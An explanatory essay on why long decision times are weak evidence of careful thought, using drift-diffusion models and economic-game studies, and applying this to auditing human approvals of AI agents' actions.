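# Why long decision times do not reliably indicate careful deliberation

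## What is a decision time, and why is a long one taken for careful thought?

In psychology, decision time is the time a person spends weighing evidence before settling on an answer. Software that asks someone to approve or reject a payment, an insurance claim or a change to a program can record a related measure, how long the person took. Managers and auditors readily take a long time as a sign that the reviewer thought about the case. But it is weaker evidence of careful thought than it seems, because the time depends on the case as well as on the person.

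Suppose a man and a woman are each working with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and changing files, and each is asked to approve the agent's next step. The man sees one dense line of code that combines several commands to find, filter and delete files. He follows the beginning, gets lost somewhere in the middle, remembers that the last twenty requests were harmless, and clicks "approve" after nine seconds. The woman sees a request to rename a single folder. She compares the old and new names with what she asked for, makes sure that nothing else will change, and also clicks "approve" after nine seconds. The log shows the same decision time for both, but if the requests had been bad, she would very probably have refused hers and he would probably have approved his.

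Requests like his occur in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and counts 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Short commands can be as opaque as long ones. A prompt to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

### Three times, and scrutiny

Everyday speech uses "decision time" for several different intervals, and much of the confusion starts there.

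Time-to-approve is the interval that a system logs between a request appearing, or the reviewer opening it, and the reviewer's approval. It is usually a by-product of recording approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have independently adopted similar arrangements, in which an agent must be able to pause before a consequential action and resume only on an explicit, recorded human decision. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises customers to log these decisions with timestamps and reviewer identities. Anyone who also knows when the request was sent can then calculate the time-to-approve. If the interval starts when the request appears and not when the reviewer opens it, it includes any time the reviewer spent on other things before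 opening the request.

Response time is a laboratory measure of the whole interval from the appearance of a question to the answer. In one task in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) measured it from the onset of the decision screen to the click on "OK". An experimenter can exclude many distractions by giving people one task and no telephone, but the interval still includes more than thought, since the person has to take in the question and move a finger.

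Decision time is the part of the response time spent weighing evidence. It excludes the time spent taking in the question, pressing the key or waiting. It can't be measured directly, so researchers estimate it with statistical models. The best known is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until there is enough for an answer. White, Curl and Sloane (2016) explain in *Using Decision Models to Enhance Investigations of Individual Differences in Cognitive Neuroscience* that such models have a separate quantity for the time spent perceiving and responding. The separation is fairly clean when people judge a flash of dots, but less clear when they read a page of text, because they weigh evidence as they read.

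An auditor has a time-to-approve, and most of the psychology research is about response times, but a claim that somebody thought hard is at best a claim about what happened during the decision time.

Scrutiny means examining the evidence in a case closely enough that one would probably refuse a bad request, however long that takes. Regulators want something similar. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the ICO, the British data-protection authority, requires a person's part in a decision to be active and more than a token gesture. The EDPS (2025), the ICO's counterpart for European Union institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, as opposed to a procedural formality. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who must approve every decision does not become an overseer by clicking "approve" without genuine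 judgment.

Scrutiny is hard to see because it concerns what the reviewer would have done with a different request. If most requests are fine, a careful reviewer and a careless one give the same answer most of the time, so a single approval of a good request could have come from either. An auditor who wants to tell them apart has to look for other evidence, and the decision time is already in the log.

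### The inference from a long time to care

Set out in steps, the usual reasoning goes like this:

1. Scrutiny takes time.
2. This approval took a long time.
3. So the reviewer scrutinised the request.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Scrutiny takes time, so if she examined the request properly, some time must have passed. The argument instead infers careful examination from the time that passed, which could have another cause. Similarly, fever raises the pulse, but a man's high pulse does not prove he has a fever, because he may have just climbed the stairs.

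Reverse inference is reasoning back from a measurement to one of several possible mental causes. The term is most common in brain imaging, and *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives an example. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. But a researcher who knows only that someone's amygdala is active cannot conclude that the person is afraid, because learning, surprise and attention activate it too.

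White and colleagues apply the argument to behaviour. If two people differ in memory, their response times and error rates should differ on a well-designed task. The reverse inference, from a difference in response times to a difference in memory, is valid only to the extent that memory alone drives the difference, and one of the two people may simply be more cautious. Krajbich and colleagues make the same distinction for intuition. Predicting that an automatic process will run faster than a deliberate one does not justify classifying a choice as automatic because it came quickly. An observer who classifies an approval as deliberate because it came slowly is making the same kind of reverse inference.

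Reverse inference can still be useful, and doctors use it routinely. *When fixing problems kills personal development* objects that some readers of Russ Poldrack, whose critique made the problem with such inferences famous, went too far when they concluded that all of them are invalid. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* attributes the weakness to signs that are not selective, meaning that several different processes can produce them. The argument about approvals therefore also needs the premise, which people rarely state, that little besides scrutiny makes an approval long.

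How strongly a long decision time indicates care depends on how often careless decisions also take a long time. In an invented example, half of an office's approvals are careful, and 80% of the careful ones take more than half a minute. If only 10% of the careless ones take that long, about nine in ten long approvals are careful. If 60% of the careless ones do, perhaps because the requests are hard to understand, only four in seven long approvals are careful, which is close to the one in two an auditor would estimate without timing them. The careful reviewers behave the same way in both cases, so knowing that care takes time is not enough to tell whether a long approval was careful.

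Scrutiny plausibly takes more time when one person is deciding on one request, since she will usually need longer to examine it than to approve it without checking. A log, however, includes decisions by different people, working on different requests with different screens. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), better-organised evidence about an agent's request was even associated with better understanding and faster decisions, though with wide uncertainty. A team that improves its approval screen may well get closer scrutiny in less time.

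### What else makes an approval long

The missing premise fails because there are several ordinary ways for an approval to take long:

- **A hard case.** The considerations for and against are close, or the request is obscure, so that even a half-hearted look takes a while to arrive at an answer.
- **A long text.** There is more to get through before the button, even for someone who skims.
- **Hesitation.** The reviewer has looked at everything she is going to look at and puts off the click, perhaps because she would get the blame.
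- **An interruption.** A colleague comes by, or another window needs attention, while the request stays open.
- **A queue.** The request waits behind others, as may have happened at the startup in *Who Approved This?* (2026), where the median time from opening a code change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours while the merging procedure and the backlog were also changing.

Better timing would solve part of this problem. Starting the timer when the reviewer opens the request, and stopping it when she switches to another window, removes most of the queue and some of the interruptions. But a hard case would still take longer even if an auditor could measure only the time spent weighing evidence. Krajbich and colleagues point to a large body of work, on memory and perception as well as economic choice, that ties response times to how easily people can tell the options apart. Difficulty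 is therefore a rival explanation for long times, however well they are measured.

Other signs of care in an approval record are also unreliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, warns designers that a string of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference for letting the agent proceed.

### Why "slow" sounds like "reflective"

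Taking a long decision time as a sign of careful thought seems more natural because of dual-process theory, which has spread far beyond psychology. In this theory, thinking comes in two kinds, one quick, automatic and associative, the other slow and deliberate. The idea is old and has had many labels. *Dual Process Theory of Thought and Default Mode Network* lists associative and rule-based thinking, intuition and deliberation, System 1 and System 2, and fast and slow thinking, the pair that Daniel Kahneman made popular. In a common version of the theory, quick thinking supplies a default answer, which slow thinking may or may not overrule.

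*Dual Process Theory* lists "slow" among the attributes that various authors have given to the second kind of thinking, along with conscious, controlled, analytic, reflective and logical. A reader who often sees these attributes together will take one, such as slowness, as a sign of the others. But they need not occur together. Six such two-way contrasts allow 64 combinations, and it would be surprising if human thinking fell into just two of them.

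Leading proponents of the theory treat slowness as typical of reflective thinking but not essential to it. *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions* adapts a table from the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich that gives reflective thinking two defining features. It requires working memory, the limited store in which people hold things in mind while using them, and it allows mental simulation, which is working through a situation that one merely supposes. The table lists "slow" among the typical correlates. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a further refinement, in which logically sound intuitions can also belong to the autonomous kind of thinking, so a quick answer need not be a bad one. Dual-process theorists can accept all of this and still expect reflection to take longer on average, but they need not infer from a long decision time that a particular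 decision involved reflection.

The popular version of the distinction between fast System 1 and slow System 2 thinking has also reached the debate about supervising AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) holds that System 1 predominates when decisions are routine, and that early evidence suggests this is how people mostly engage with AI coding agents. Anyone who accepts this will be tempted to treat a longer pause before a click as a sign that System 2 has taken over.

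### Who proposes to use approval times

The clearest proposal comes from Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. They sort agents into tiers by how much the agent does on its own. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. To qualify, a bank must do more than configure the software to ask for approval. Its reviewers "should be taking time over approvals" and should sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show consistently reflexive acceptance, the agent counts as T3, a more autonomous tier, whatever its settings.

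Other publications recommend the same measurement in passing. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that organisations track dwell time, roughly how long a reviewer stays on a request, among other figures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the median review time with the time available for the decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists the time spent on reviews among the things to verify, for the sensible reason that declaring human oversight does not prove it.

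All of them call for other evidence alongside the time, such as rejection rates or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which is a real safeguard. But decision time depends on the mix of requests as well as on how carefully reviewers read them. If a bank's agent started sending harder requests, approval times would tend to lengthen, and the record would look more like T2 even if the reviewers paid no more attention than before.

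## How does gathering evidence turn into a decision time?

The drift-diffusion model is the standard account of how people choose between two options, such as approving and refusing. It is one of the sequential-sampling models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence over time and decides once there is enough.

### One decision, step by step

Much of the research uses a cloud of dots on a screen. Some dots move together to the left or right while the others jump about at random, and a volunteer presses a key to show which way she thinks the cloud is moving. A single glance can mislead her, because the random dots may happen to move the wrong way. So she keeps looking, and later glances add to the evidence from earlier ones or cancel it.

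*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) simulates evidence gathering as a walk in small steps. A counter starts at 10, and each step raises it by one with probability 0.6 or lowers it by one with probability 0.4. If the counter reaches 20, the volunteer gives the right answer, and if it falls to 0, she gives the wrong one. By exact calculation, the walk ends at the right answer 98% of the time and takes 48 steps on average.

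A harder cloud might lower the chance of an upward step to 0.55. The walk then ends correctly only 88% of the time and takes 76 steps on average. If the cloud is just as hard but the volunteer settles for less evidence, so the counter starts at 6 and the two answers lie at 0 and 12, she is right 77% of the time after an average of 32 steps. Worse evidence lengthened the walk and a lower standard shortened it, so someone who knew only the number of steps could not tell whether the evidence or the standard had changed.

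The drift-diffusion model makes the steps so small that the evidence moves continuously. Four quantities describe a decision.

The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the right answer. It is higher for easier cases, but it also depends on the person. Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*, gave 125 people 18 tasks and found that their drift rates were strongly related to their general intelligence. A reviewer who writes shell commands every day presumably also has a higher drift rate on a dense line of code than one who doesn't.

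Caution, a, is the distance between the two boundaries, which sets how much evidence a person requires before deciding. The starting point, z, is the position between the boundaries from which evidence begins to accumulate. A starting point halfway between them is neutral, and any other is a starting-point bias towards the answer at the nearer boundary.

In its simple form, the model adds non-decision time, for taking in the question and responding, to the decision time. Non-decision time can be most of the total response time. In one of Ratcliff and McKoon's experiments with dots, people took between 0.55 and 0.66 seconds on average, depending on the difficulty, and their estimated non-decision time was about 0.42 seconds.

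Noise always accompanies the drift, so the same reviewer could look at the same request twice with the same caution and finish at different times, occasionally with different answers.

### Where the model comes from and what it fits

The mathematics is older than its use in psychology. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to inspect a batch of goods without testing more items than necessary. An inspector tests items one at a time. After each, she calculates how probable the results so far would be if the batch were good, and divides that by how probable they would be if it were bad. She keeps testing until this ratio rises above an upper limit, when she accepts the batch, or falls below a lower one, when she rejects it. On average she tests fewer items than she would with a fixed sample size and the same error rates. The logarithm of the ratio is a running total that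 goes up or down with each item, so it follows a random walk between two boundaries.

Mervyn Stone applied this idea to reaction times in 1960, and in 1978 Roger Ratcliff used a continuous version in a theory of how people retrieve memories. The early random-walk models predicted that if a person starts halfway between the boundaries, her wrong answers will take as long on average as her right ones. Ratcliff and McKoon report that the data almost always contradict this.

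Ratcliff addressed this by letting the drift rate vary from one trial to the next. Suppose the drift rate is high on half of the trials, where answers take 400 milliseconds and 5% are wrong, and low on the other half, where answers take 600 milliseconds and 20% are wrong. Within each half, right and wrong answers take equally long. Over all the trials, however, wrong answers average 560 milliseconds and right ones about 490, because most of the mistakes come from the slow half. In other experiments, wrong answers are faster than right ones. Variation in the starting point explains this, because a person who happens to begin near the wrong boundary can reach it quickly.

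van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, describe how the model grew by such additions as researchers met more complicated data. One might suspect that a model with enough additions will fit anything. The main reply is that it has to fit a lot at once: the share of right answers and the whole distribution of times, separately for right and wrong answers. The distributions have a characteristic form, with a steep rise and a long tail of slow responses, and difficulty and caution stretch them differently. When a case gets harder, the slowest responses are delayed by about four times as much as the fastest. When a person gets more cautious, the ratio is typically about two to one.

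The model also does not fit all data. In one well-known dataset from monkeys judging moving dots, decision times spread almost symmetrically around their average, which a constant drift rate does not explain well. Jochen Ditterich explained these times with a model in which evidence comes in faster over time. Ratcliff and McKoon ran a similar task with students and found the usual long tail of slow decisions.

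### Accuracy and average time

The arithmetic is easiest for a reviewer who starts halfway between the boundaries and has the same drift rate on every case of a given kind. If one also chooses the units so that the noise has a size of one, two short formulas give her results:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows.

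Both formulas follow from Wald's analysis of the running total. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, a total that has moved a distance x towards one of them makes that answer exp(2vx) times as likely as the other. The reviewer stops when the total has moved a/2, at odds of exp(va) to one, and the accuracy formula is those odds written as a probability. The total ends up a/2 in the right direction when she is right and a/2 in the wrong direction when she is wrong, so its average movement is a/2 times the difference between her accuracy and her error rate. That difference equals tanh(va/2). The total moves at an average speed of v, so dividing its average movement by v gives the average time.

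Accuracy depends only on the product of drift rate and caution. If an unclear request halves a reviewer's drift rate, she can keep the same accuracy by doubling her caution, but she will take four times as long.

### Two reviewers and two requests

This example applies the model to approvals, using invented values and ten seconds as the unit of time. A hard request has a drift rate of 0.5, so over ten seconds the evidence moves half a unit in the right direction on average, while noise typically moves it a whole unit in either direction. An easy request has a drift rate of 2. A careless reviewer sets his boundaries 2 units apart, and a careful reviewer sets hers 3.7 units apart. The value 3.7 was chosen so that two of the decision times match.

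| | Hard request (v = 0.5) | Easy request (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Low caution (a = 2) | 9.2 seconds, 73% right | 4.8 seconds, 98% right |
| High caution (a = 3.7) | 26.9 seconds, 86% right | 9.2 seconds, 99.9% right |

The careless reviewer on the hard request and the careful reviewer on the easy one both take 9.2 seconds on average, but he is wrong more than a quarter of the time and she is wrong about once in 1,600 decisions. An auditor who checked every approval that took less than eight seconds would check the careless reviewer's typical decision on an easy request, which he gets right 98% of the time, but not his typical decision on a hard request.

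The choice of 3.7 is not a special case, because any reviewer more careful than he is would take exactly as long on some easier request as he takes on the hard one.

On both requests in the table, the more careful reviewer takes longer and makes fewer mistakes, as intuition suggests. An auditor could therefore learn something about how careful two reviewers are by comparing their average times on identical requests, provided they were equally skilled and read at about the same speed.

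Caution and difficulty also multiply each other's effect on decision time. The hard request takes the careless reviewer 4.4 seconds longer than the easy one and the careful reviewer 17.7 seconds longer, though it is harder by the same amount for both. This causes a problem in research on ageing, where psychologists often subtract people's times on easy trials from their times on hard ones. In *The Mapping Between Transformed Reaction Time Costs and Models of Processing*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) simulated two groups with the same average drift rates and made one of them more cautious. The cautious group had the larger difference between hard and easy trials, so it looked worse at the hard ones although it was just as good at them.

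Decision times also vary widely around their averages. With these values, the careless reviewer's times on the hard request average 9.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 7.4 seconds. For the careful reviewer on the easy request, the standard deviation is 4.8 seconds. This difference in spread is useful to a researcher with hundreds of decisions by the same person on comparable cases, but an auditor can't measure spread from a single nine-second approval.

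As the drift rate falls to zero, a case becomes impossible to judge, and the average decision time rises towards a²/4. That is 10 seconds for the careless reviewer and 34 seconds for the careful one, and both are then right half the time. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues also describe long decision times and answers close to guessing when drift rates are near zero. A prompt that shows a command but not its effect on the reviewer's files may produce a drift rate near zero. If reviewers treat such prompts as ordinary decisions, the longest times in the log will include approvals that were little better than guesses.

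### Starting close to "approve"

So far both reviewers have started from neutral, which is unlikely for someone who has just approved twenty harmless requests in a row. Let the upper boundary stand for "approve" and the lower one for "refuse", so that a bad request has a negative drift rate. For any starting point z between 0 and a, the chance that a request passes is:

chance of approval = (1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va))

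Suppose the careless reviewer, with a = 2, gets a bad request that is hard to see through, with v = −0.5. If he starts from neutral, at z = 1, he approves it 27% of the time and takes 9.2 seconds on average. If he starts 90% of the way to "approve", at z = 1.8, he approves it 79% of the time and takes 4.4 seconds on average. From this second starting point, his approvals take 2.3 seconds on average, while his refusals take 12.4 seconds because the evidence has to travel almost the whole distance between the boundaries.

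His approvals of equally hard good requests also take 2.3 seconds on average. In this simple version of the model, approvals of good and bad requests take the same time whenever the evidence is equally strong in both cases, whatever the reviewer's starting point. Even a perfect record of his decision times would not show which of these approvals were mistakes.

Before each block of trials, Ratcliff and McKoon told seventeen students that 75% of the clouds of dots would move in a particular direction. The students answered faster and more accurately when the cloud did move that way. In the fitted model, their starting point was about a third of the way from the likelier answer's boundary to the other, instead of halfway. The expectation only slightly affected how they took in the dots. Approval queues are often far more lopsided than three to one, so a stronger bias there would not be surprising.

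In Wald's terms, a starting point of 1.8, which is 90% of the way from one boundary to the other, is a mild prejudice. It amounts to being 69% sure that the request is fine before looking at it, and the careless reviewer stops when he is 73% sure about a hard request. If he expected 95% of requests to be fine, he would start past the boundary and have no reason to look at all. Real reviewers probably don't set their starting points this precisely. But a reviewer who requires little certainty and has seen a long run of good requests may stop looking even if he isn't lazy.

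### Where scrutiny sits in the model

Caution is the closest of the four quantities to scrutiny, though the two are not the same. A reviewer can raise her caution more easily than the other three by deciding to be careful, and raising it makes her refuse more bad requests as long as the evidence favors refusing them. But her chance of refusing a bad request also depends on her starting point and on the drift rate, which depends on what she examines and how well.

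Suppose the careless reviewer is also listening to a meeting, so he takes in only half as much from the easy request while the noise stays the same. His drift rate falls from 2 to 1, his average decision time rises from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds, and his accuracy falls from 98% to 88%. Because his decisions take longer, he looks more thoughtful in the log when he is distracted.

A reviewer can also weigh evidence that has little to do with the danger. Reviewers who judge a prompt to run a Python set-up script by how routine it looks will collect evidence for approving it, whatever the script contains. If that evidence builds up at a rate of 0.5, the careless reviewer approves the script 73% of the time, while the careful one spends 26.9 seconds and approves it 86% of the time. If the script is harmful, the extra caution makes the mistake more likely. The careful reviewer would do better to open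 the script, because that would change the evidence she is weighing.

Finally, a reviewer may not sample evidence at all. He opens the request, answers a message, comes back and clicks. The drift-diffusion model does not describe this, and the logged time can be any length. Researchers call such responses contaminants and try to keep them out of their estimates. Ratcliff and McKoon usually discard no more than 2% to 3% of responses as too fast or too slow, and allow for a small share of lapses among the rest. Lerche (2016), in *Parameter Estimation in Diffusion Modeling*, cites an earlier judgment that data with more than 5% contaminants are unusable for fitting the model, though she thinks this still needs testing. In an approval queue, reviewers could click without looking at the request far more often than that, and those are the clicks an auditor wants to find.

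### Does each quantity respond to its own cause?

All of this depends on the estimated quantities measuring what their names suggest. The one called "caution" could have little to do with being careful. Researchers have checked by varying one thing at a time and seeing which estimates change.

Ratcliff and McKoon did this for difficulty and for caution. In their first experiment, fifteen students each made 960 judgments about displays in which 5% to 50% of the dots moved together. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 94%. A model in which only the drift rate changed with difficulty closely fitted both accuracy and response times, and the drift rate was almost nine times as high at the easiest level as at the hardest.

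In the second experiment, fourteen students alternated between blocks in which they had to be as quick as possible and blocks in which they had to be as accurate as possible. The researchers could explain the change by caution alone, which was about 40% higher under accuracy instructions, while drift rates stayed the same. The students gained little from the extra caution. Their accuracy rose by at most six percentage points, while their median times rose by 120 to 200 milliseconds, which is a lot for decisions that take around half a second.

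Other groups have found similar results with different tasks. Voss, Rothermund and Voss (2004), in *Interpreting the Parameters of the Diffusion Model*, had people tell two colours apart. They made the colours more alike in one condition and told people to work carefully and avoid mistakes in another. *Modeling violations of the race model inequality in bimodal paradigms* cites their work as one of four studies that justify treating the model's quantities as real features of a decision. Arnold, Bröder and Bayen (2014), in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, ran three memory experiments. Each change they made mainly affected the intended quantity but had smaller effects on the others.

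The most persistent of these side effects comes from instructing people to be accurate. Lerche and Voss note that this typically lengthens the estimated non-decision time as well as raising caution. In the blinded project behind *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, different teams analysed the same experiments in their own ways. Lerche reports that, on average, 62.7% of the teams also found a change in non-decision time when the experimenters had varied instructions about speed and accuracy, compared with 12.9% when the instructions had stayed the same.

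Part of this may be an estimation error. When Lerche simulated decisions that differed only in caution, the estimates still showed a small difference in non-decision time, about half the size of the difference in caution. But part of it may be real, since people trying to avoid mistakes could well read more slowly and press the key more deliberately. Lerche also mentions studies in which strong pressure to be fast lowered the drift rate, as though hurried people took in worse evidence as well as less of it.

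### Decisions that take longer than a second or two

Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for fast, single-stage decisions, with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds, which excludes tasks that need reasoning. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists similar conditions, including that the model's quantities stay constant while a person decides. Reviewing an agent's request doesn't meet most of these conditions. A reviewer reads the command, looks up an option she doesn't know, checks which folder it applies to and perhaps starts again. Her drift rate will differ between these stages, and her caution may fall as time passes, which would bring the boundaries closer together.

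Lerche calls the time limit of 1.5 seconds arbitrary and knows of no experiment that justifies it. To test it, she and her colleagues showed people four rectangles with blue borders and four with red ones, and asked which colour covered the larger area. Baseline trials took 7.43 seconds on average. Some people looked for pairs of similar rectangles, others mentally merged rectangles of one colour, and many probably changed method along the way or checked their answer, so the task very likely violated the model's assumptions.

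Even so, most of the estimates changed as planned. Harder problems affected the drift rate, instructions about speed and accuracy affected caution, and having to press the key three times affected non-decision time, about as cleanly as in fast tasks. The exception was the starting point. The researchers tried to move it by rewarding one answer more than the other, but the reward changed the drift rate instead. Other researchers had found the same in a fast task, so the long decision times may not be the cause.

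In a later study of 125 participants, Lerche and colleagues included tasks that took around 0.6 seconds and others that took around three seconds, and they conclude that the model can describe both. This is encouraging for measurement, but it doesn't show that people who compare rectangles for seven seconds add up evidence in one continuous process. Lerche suggests that a chain of several diffusion processes may describe complex judgments better, and she leaves open whether the results carry over to trials of up to 30 seconds.

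The 26.9 seconds in the table are therefore an extrapolation, and a review that takes ten minutes is even further from anything in these experiments. But the two equal times require only that harder requests and greater caution each lengthen a decision, as they did with both the rectangles and the dots. They don't depend on the details of the drift-diffusion model either. Hedge and colleagues repeated their simulations with a different model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately, and found the same broad pattern, with cautious people still looking worse at hard trials than they were.

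## When one kind of choice takes longer, is it the more reflective one?

The dot and rectangle tasks have right answers, and the experimenter decides how hard they are to see. Psychologists and economists have also timed choices without a right answer, such as whether to share money with a stranger. Many of them inferred, as an auditor does from a log, that people must be reflecting more when they make the kind of choice that takes longer.

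The best-known example concerns generosity. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) asked whether people are naturally selfish and cooperate only through self-control, or cooperate spontaneously and become selfish once they start calculating. They ran ten studies using economic games, in which players' choices determine how much money they and others receive.

In the main game, a public-goods game, four strangers get 40 units of money each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally, so each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 80 units instead of 40. But a player earns more by keeping her own money, whatever the others do. People who decided faster contributed more, and Rand, Greene and Nowak took this to suggest that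 cooperation is the intuitive response.

Other researchers found the opposite. *Cognitive conflict in social dilemmas* mentions a simpler money-sharing game in which the faster participants made the more selfish choices. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a hypothesis for each result, one that generosity is instinctive and therefore fast, and another that it is slow because a generous player has to find out what the other person would get and weigh it against her own payoff.

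### How the choice of options decides which answer looks fast

Krajbich and colleagues argue that both results could come from something simpler: strength of preference, or how much more a person likes one option than the other. People take longest to choose when they like the two options about equally, and less time as the difference grows. A strong preference is like clear evidence in the dots task, so it corresponds to a high drift rate.

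They illustrate the consequence with two experimenters who want to know whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. Each experimenter times volunteers as they make a series of choices between an ale and a bourbon. One happens to stock renowned craft ales and cheap bourbons, and the other stocks cheap ales and premium bourbons.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a clear preference takes two seconds and a near-tie takes four. In the experiment with the good ales, 60 pairs out of 100 are clear wins for ale, 10 are clear wins for bourbon, and 30 are near-ties that split evenly. Ale choices then take 2.4 seconds on average and bourbon choices 3.2 seconds, because most of the bourbon choices were close calls. With the good bourbons, the numbers are reversed. Each experimenter could publish a significant result about which drink people prefer by instinct, and the two results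 would contradict each other even though everyone chose in the same way.

The same thing would happen if both experimenters used the same drinks but one of them recruited more bourbon drinkers.

The same thing happens with approvals. If an AI agent mostly makes requests that are plainly fine, a reviewer will approve most of them quickly, and many of her refusals will be close calls that take longer. If she moves to a queue of suspected spam, where most messages should plainly be rejected, her refusals will be the quick decisions. A manager who assumed slower decisions were more thoughtful would conclude that she became careless about refusals when she changed queues.

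### Three experiments on selfishness and patience

To test the argument on real choices, Krajbich and colleagues used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the receiver has no say. Thirty volunteers in a brain scanner each made 70 choices between a division that was better for themselves and one that was better for the receiver. The analysis leaves out five who always chose the selfish option, because they had no generous choices to compare. For the other 25, the average of each person's median time was 2,822 milliseconds for selfish choices and 3,100 for generous ones. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

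These volunteers chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so most of them faced more easy selfish choices than easy generous ones. The more often a person chose selfishly, the longer their generous choices took compared with their selfish ones (a correlation of 0.6). For people who chose each option about half the time, the difference was close to zero. By the reasoning of Rand, Greene and Nowak, the slower generous choices would instead mean that selfishness is intuitive here and generosity is reflective.

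The researchers then measured how close in value the two options in each choice had been to the person choosing. From her decisions they estimated how much weight she gave to the receiver's money, with separate weights for when she would end up richer than the receiver and when poorer. These weights turn each division into a single value. Suppose one option gives her 60 francs and the receiver 20, and the other gives them 50 each. If she puts 30% of the weight on the receiver's money and 70% on her own, the options are worth 48 and 50 to her, nearly a tie. If she puts only 10% on the receiver's money, they are worth 56 and 50, and the selfish option is clearly better for her.

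Decision times fell as the gap between the two values grew. When the gap was the same, selfish and generous choices took about the same time, and the type of choice had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.38). With 25 people, the study can't rule out a small difference, but the result removes the original reason for believing in one. The method didn't guarantee this result, because the values were estimated from which options people chose, not from how long they took.

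A second dataset concerned patience. Forty-one people each made 216 choices between $25 that day and a larger sum, up to $54, one week to 200 days later. Some researchers have argued that immediate rewards appeal to a fast, impulsive process and delayed ones to a slow, deliberate one. The offers were well balanced, and people took the immediate money 53% of the time. Immediate choices took 1,169 milliseconds and delayed ones 1,229, a difference that was not significant.

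Krajbich and colleagues then deliberately unbalanced the data, as an experimenter with a different set of offers might have done by accident. They used an earlier study's estimate of how steeply people typically discount money they have to wait for. At that rate, $40 in 100 days is worth only $20 now, while $40 in 30 days is worth about $31. They used the rate to select 140 of the 216 offers so that the immediate money was more attractive overall. People had taken the immediate money in 68% of these choices, and doing so now looked significantly faster than choosing to wait, at 1,152 milliseconds against 1,257.

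Nobody's thinking had changed, because these were the same people's answers with 76 questions left out. As in the dictator game, the type of choice had no detectable effect on decision time once the analysis accounted for how far apart the two options were in value (p = 0.81). This test was more sensitive because it included more than 5,000 choices.

The third experiment used the public-goods game again and varied the cost of contributing. Krajbich and colleagues recruited 204 students in Zurich and analysed the 175 who answered two questions about the rules correctly. Each student made one decision at each of three rates of return, in varying order. A contributed unit returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to every member of the group; Rand, Greene and Nowak had used 0.5. At 0.9, contributing all 40 units costs a player 4 and gives each of the others 36. At 0.3, it costs her 28 and gives each of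 the others 12.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half gave | Slower half gave | Correlation of time with giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% | +0.34 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% | −0.15 |

The faster half gave more only when giving was cheap, but they should have given more at every rate if quick decisions were intuitive and intuition favoured giving. At 0.3 they clearly gave less. At 0.5, the original rate, they also gave less, the opposite of what Rand, Greene and Nowak had found, though the difference was not significant. Krajbich and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier study had given slightly more than half of their money on average, while their own participants gave slightly less than half, so strength of preference could explain both results.

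The reversal at 0.9 is weaker evidence than the result at 0.3, since the correlation is small and barely significant. But the faster half also responded more to the change in price, with contributions rising from 14% to 70%, compared with 38% to 58% for the slower half. Dual-process theorists usually expect intuition to be less sensitive than deliberation to the details of a choice. The faster half did not consist of the same people at each rate, so this doesn't show that any individual was more sensitive when quick, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the quick deciders were following a fixed habit of giving.

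### Conflict as the reason for slow choices

David Rand, who had helped make the original claim, soon tested it with Evans and Dillon. After seven studies, reported in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (2015), they concluded that researchers should not treat response times as a direct measure of intuition or reflection.

Their first three studies looked at how much people gave as well as whether they gave. People who gave nothing or everything decided quickly, and people who gave something in between took longer, so a graph of time against generosity looks like an upside-down U. Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, show the same curve for 1,454 people who played either a public-goods game or a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

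This shape can explain why earlier studies disagreed. Imagine 100 players, of whom 50 decide slowly and give half their money. Of the 50 who decide quickly, 40 give nothing and 10 give everything. The quick players give 20% on average and the slow ones 50%, so generosity looks reflective. If instead 10 of the quick players give nothing and 40 give everything, the quick players give 80% on average, and generosity looks intuitive. The two groups of 100 differ only in how many players are selfish, and both results can occur even if everyone is equally reflective.

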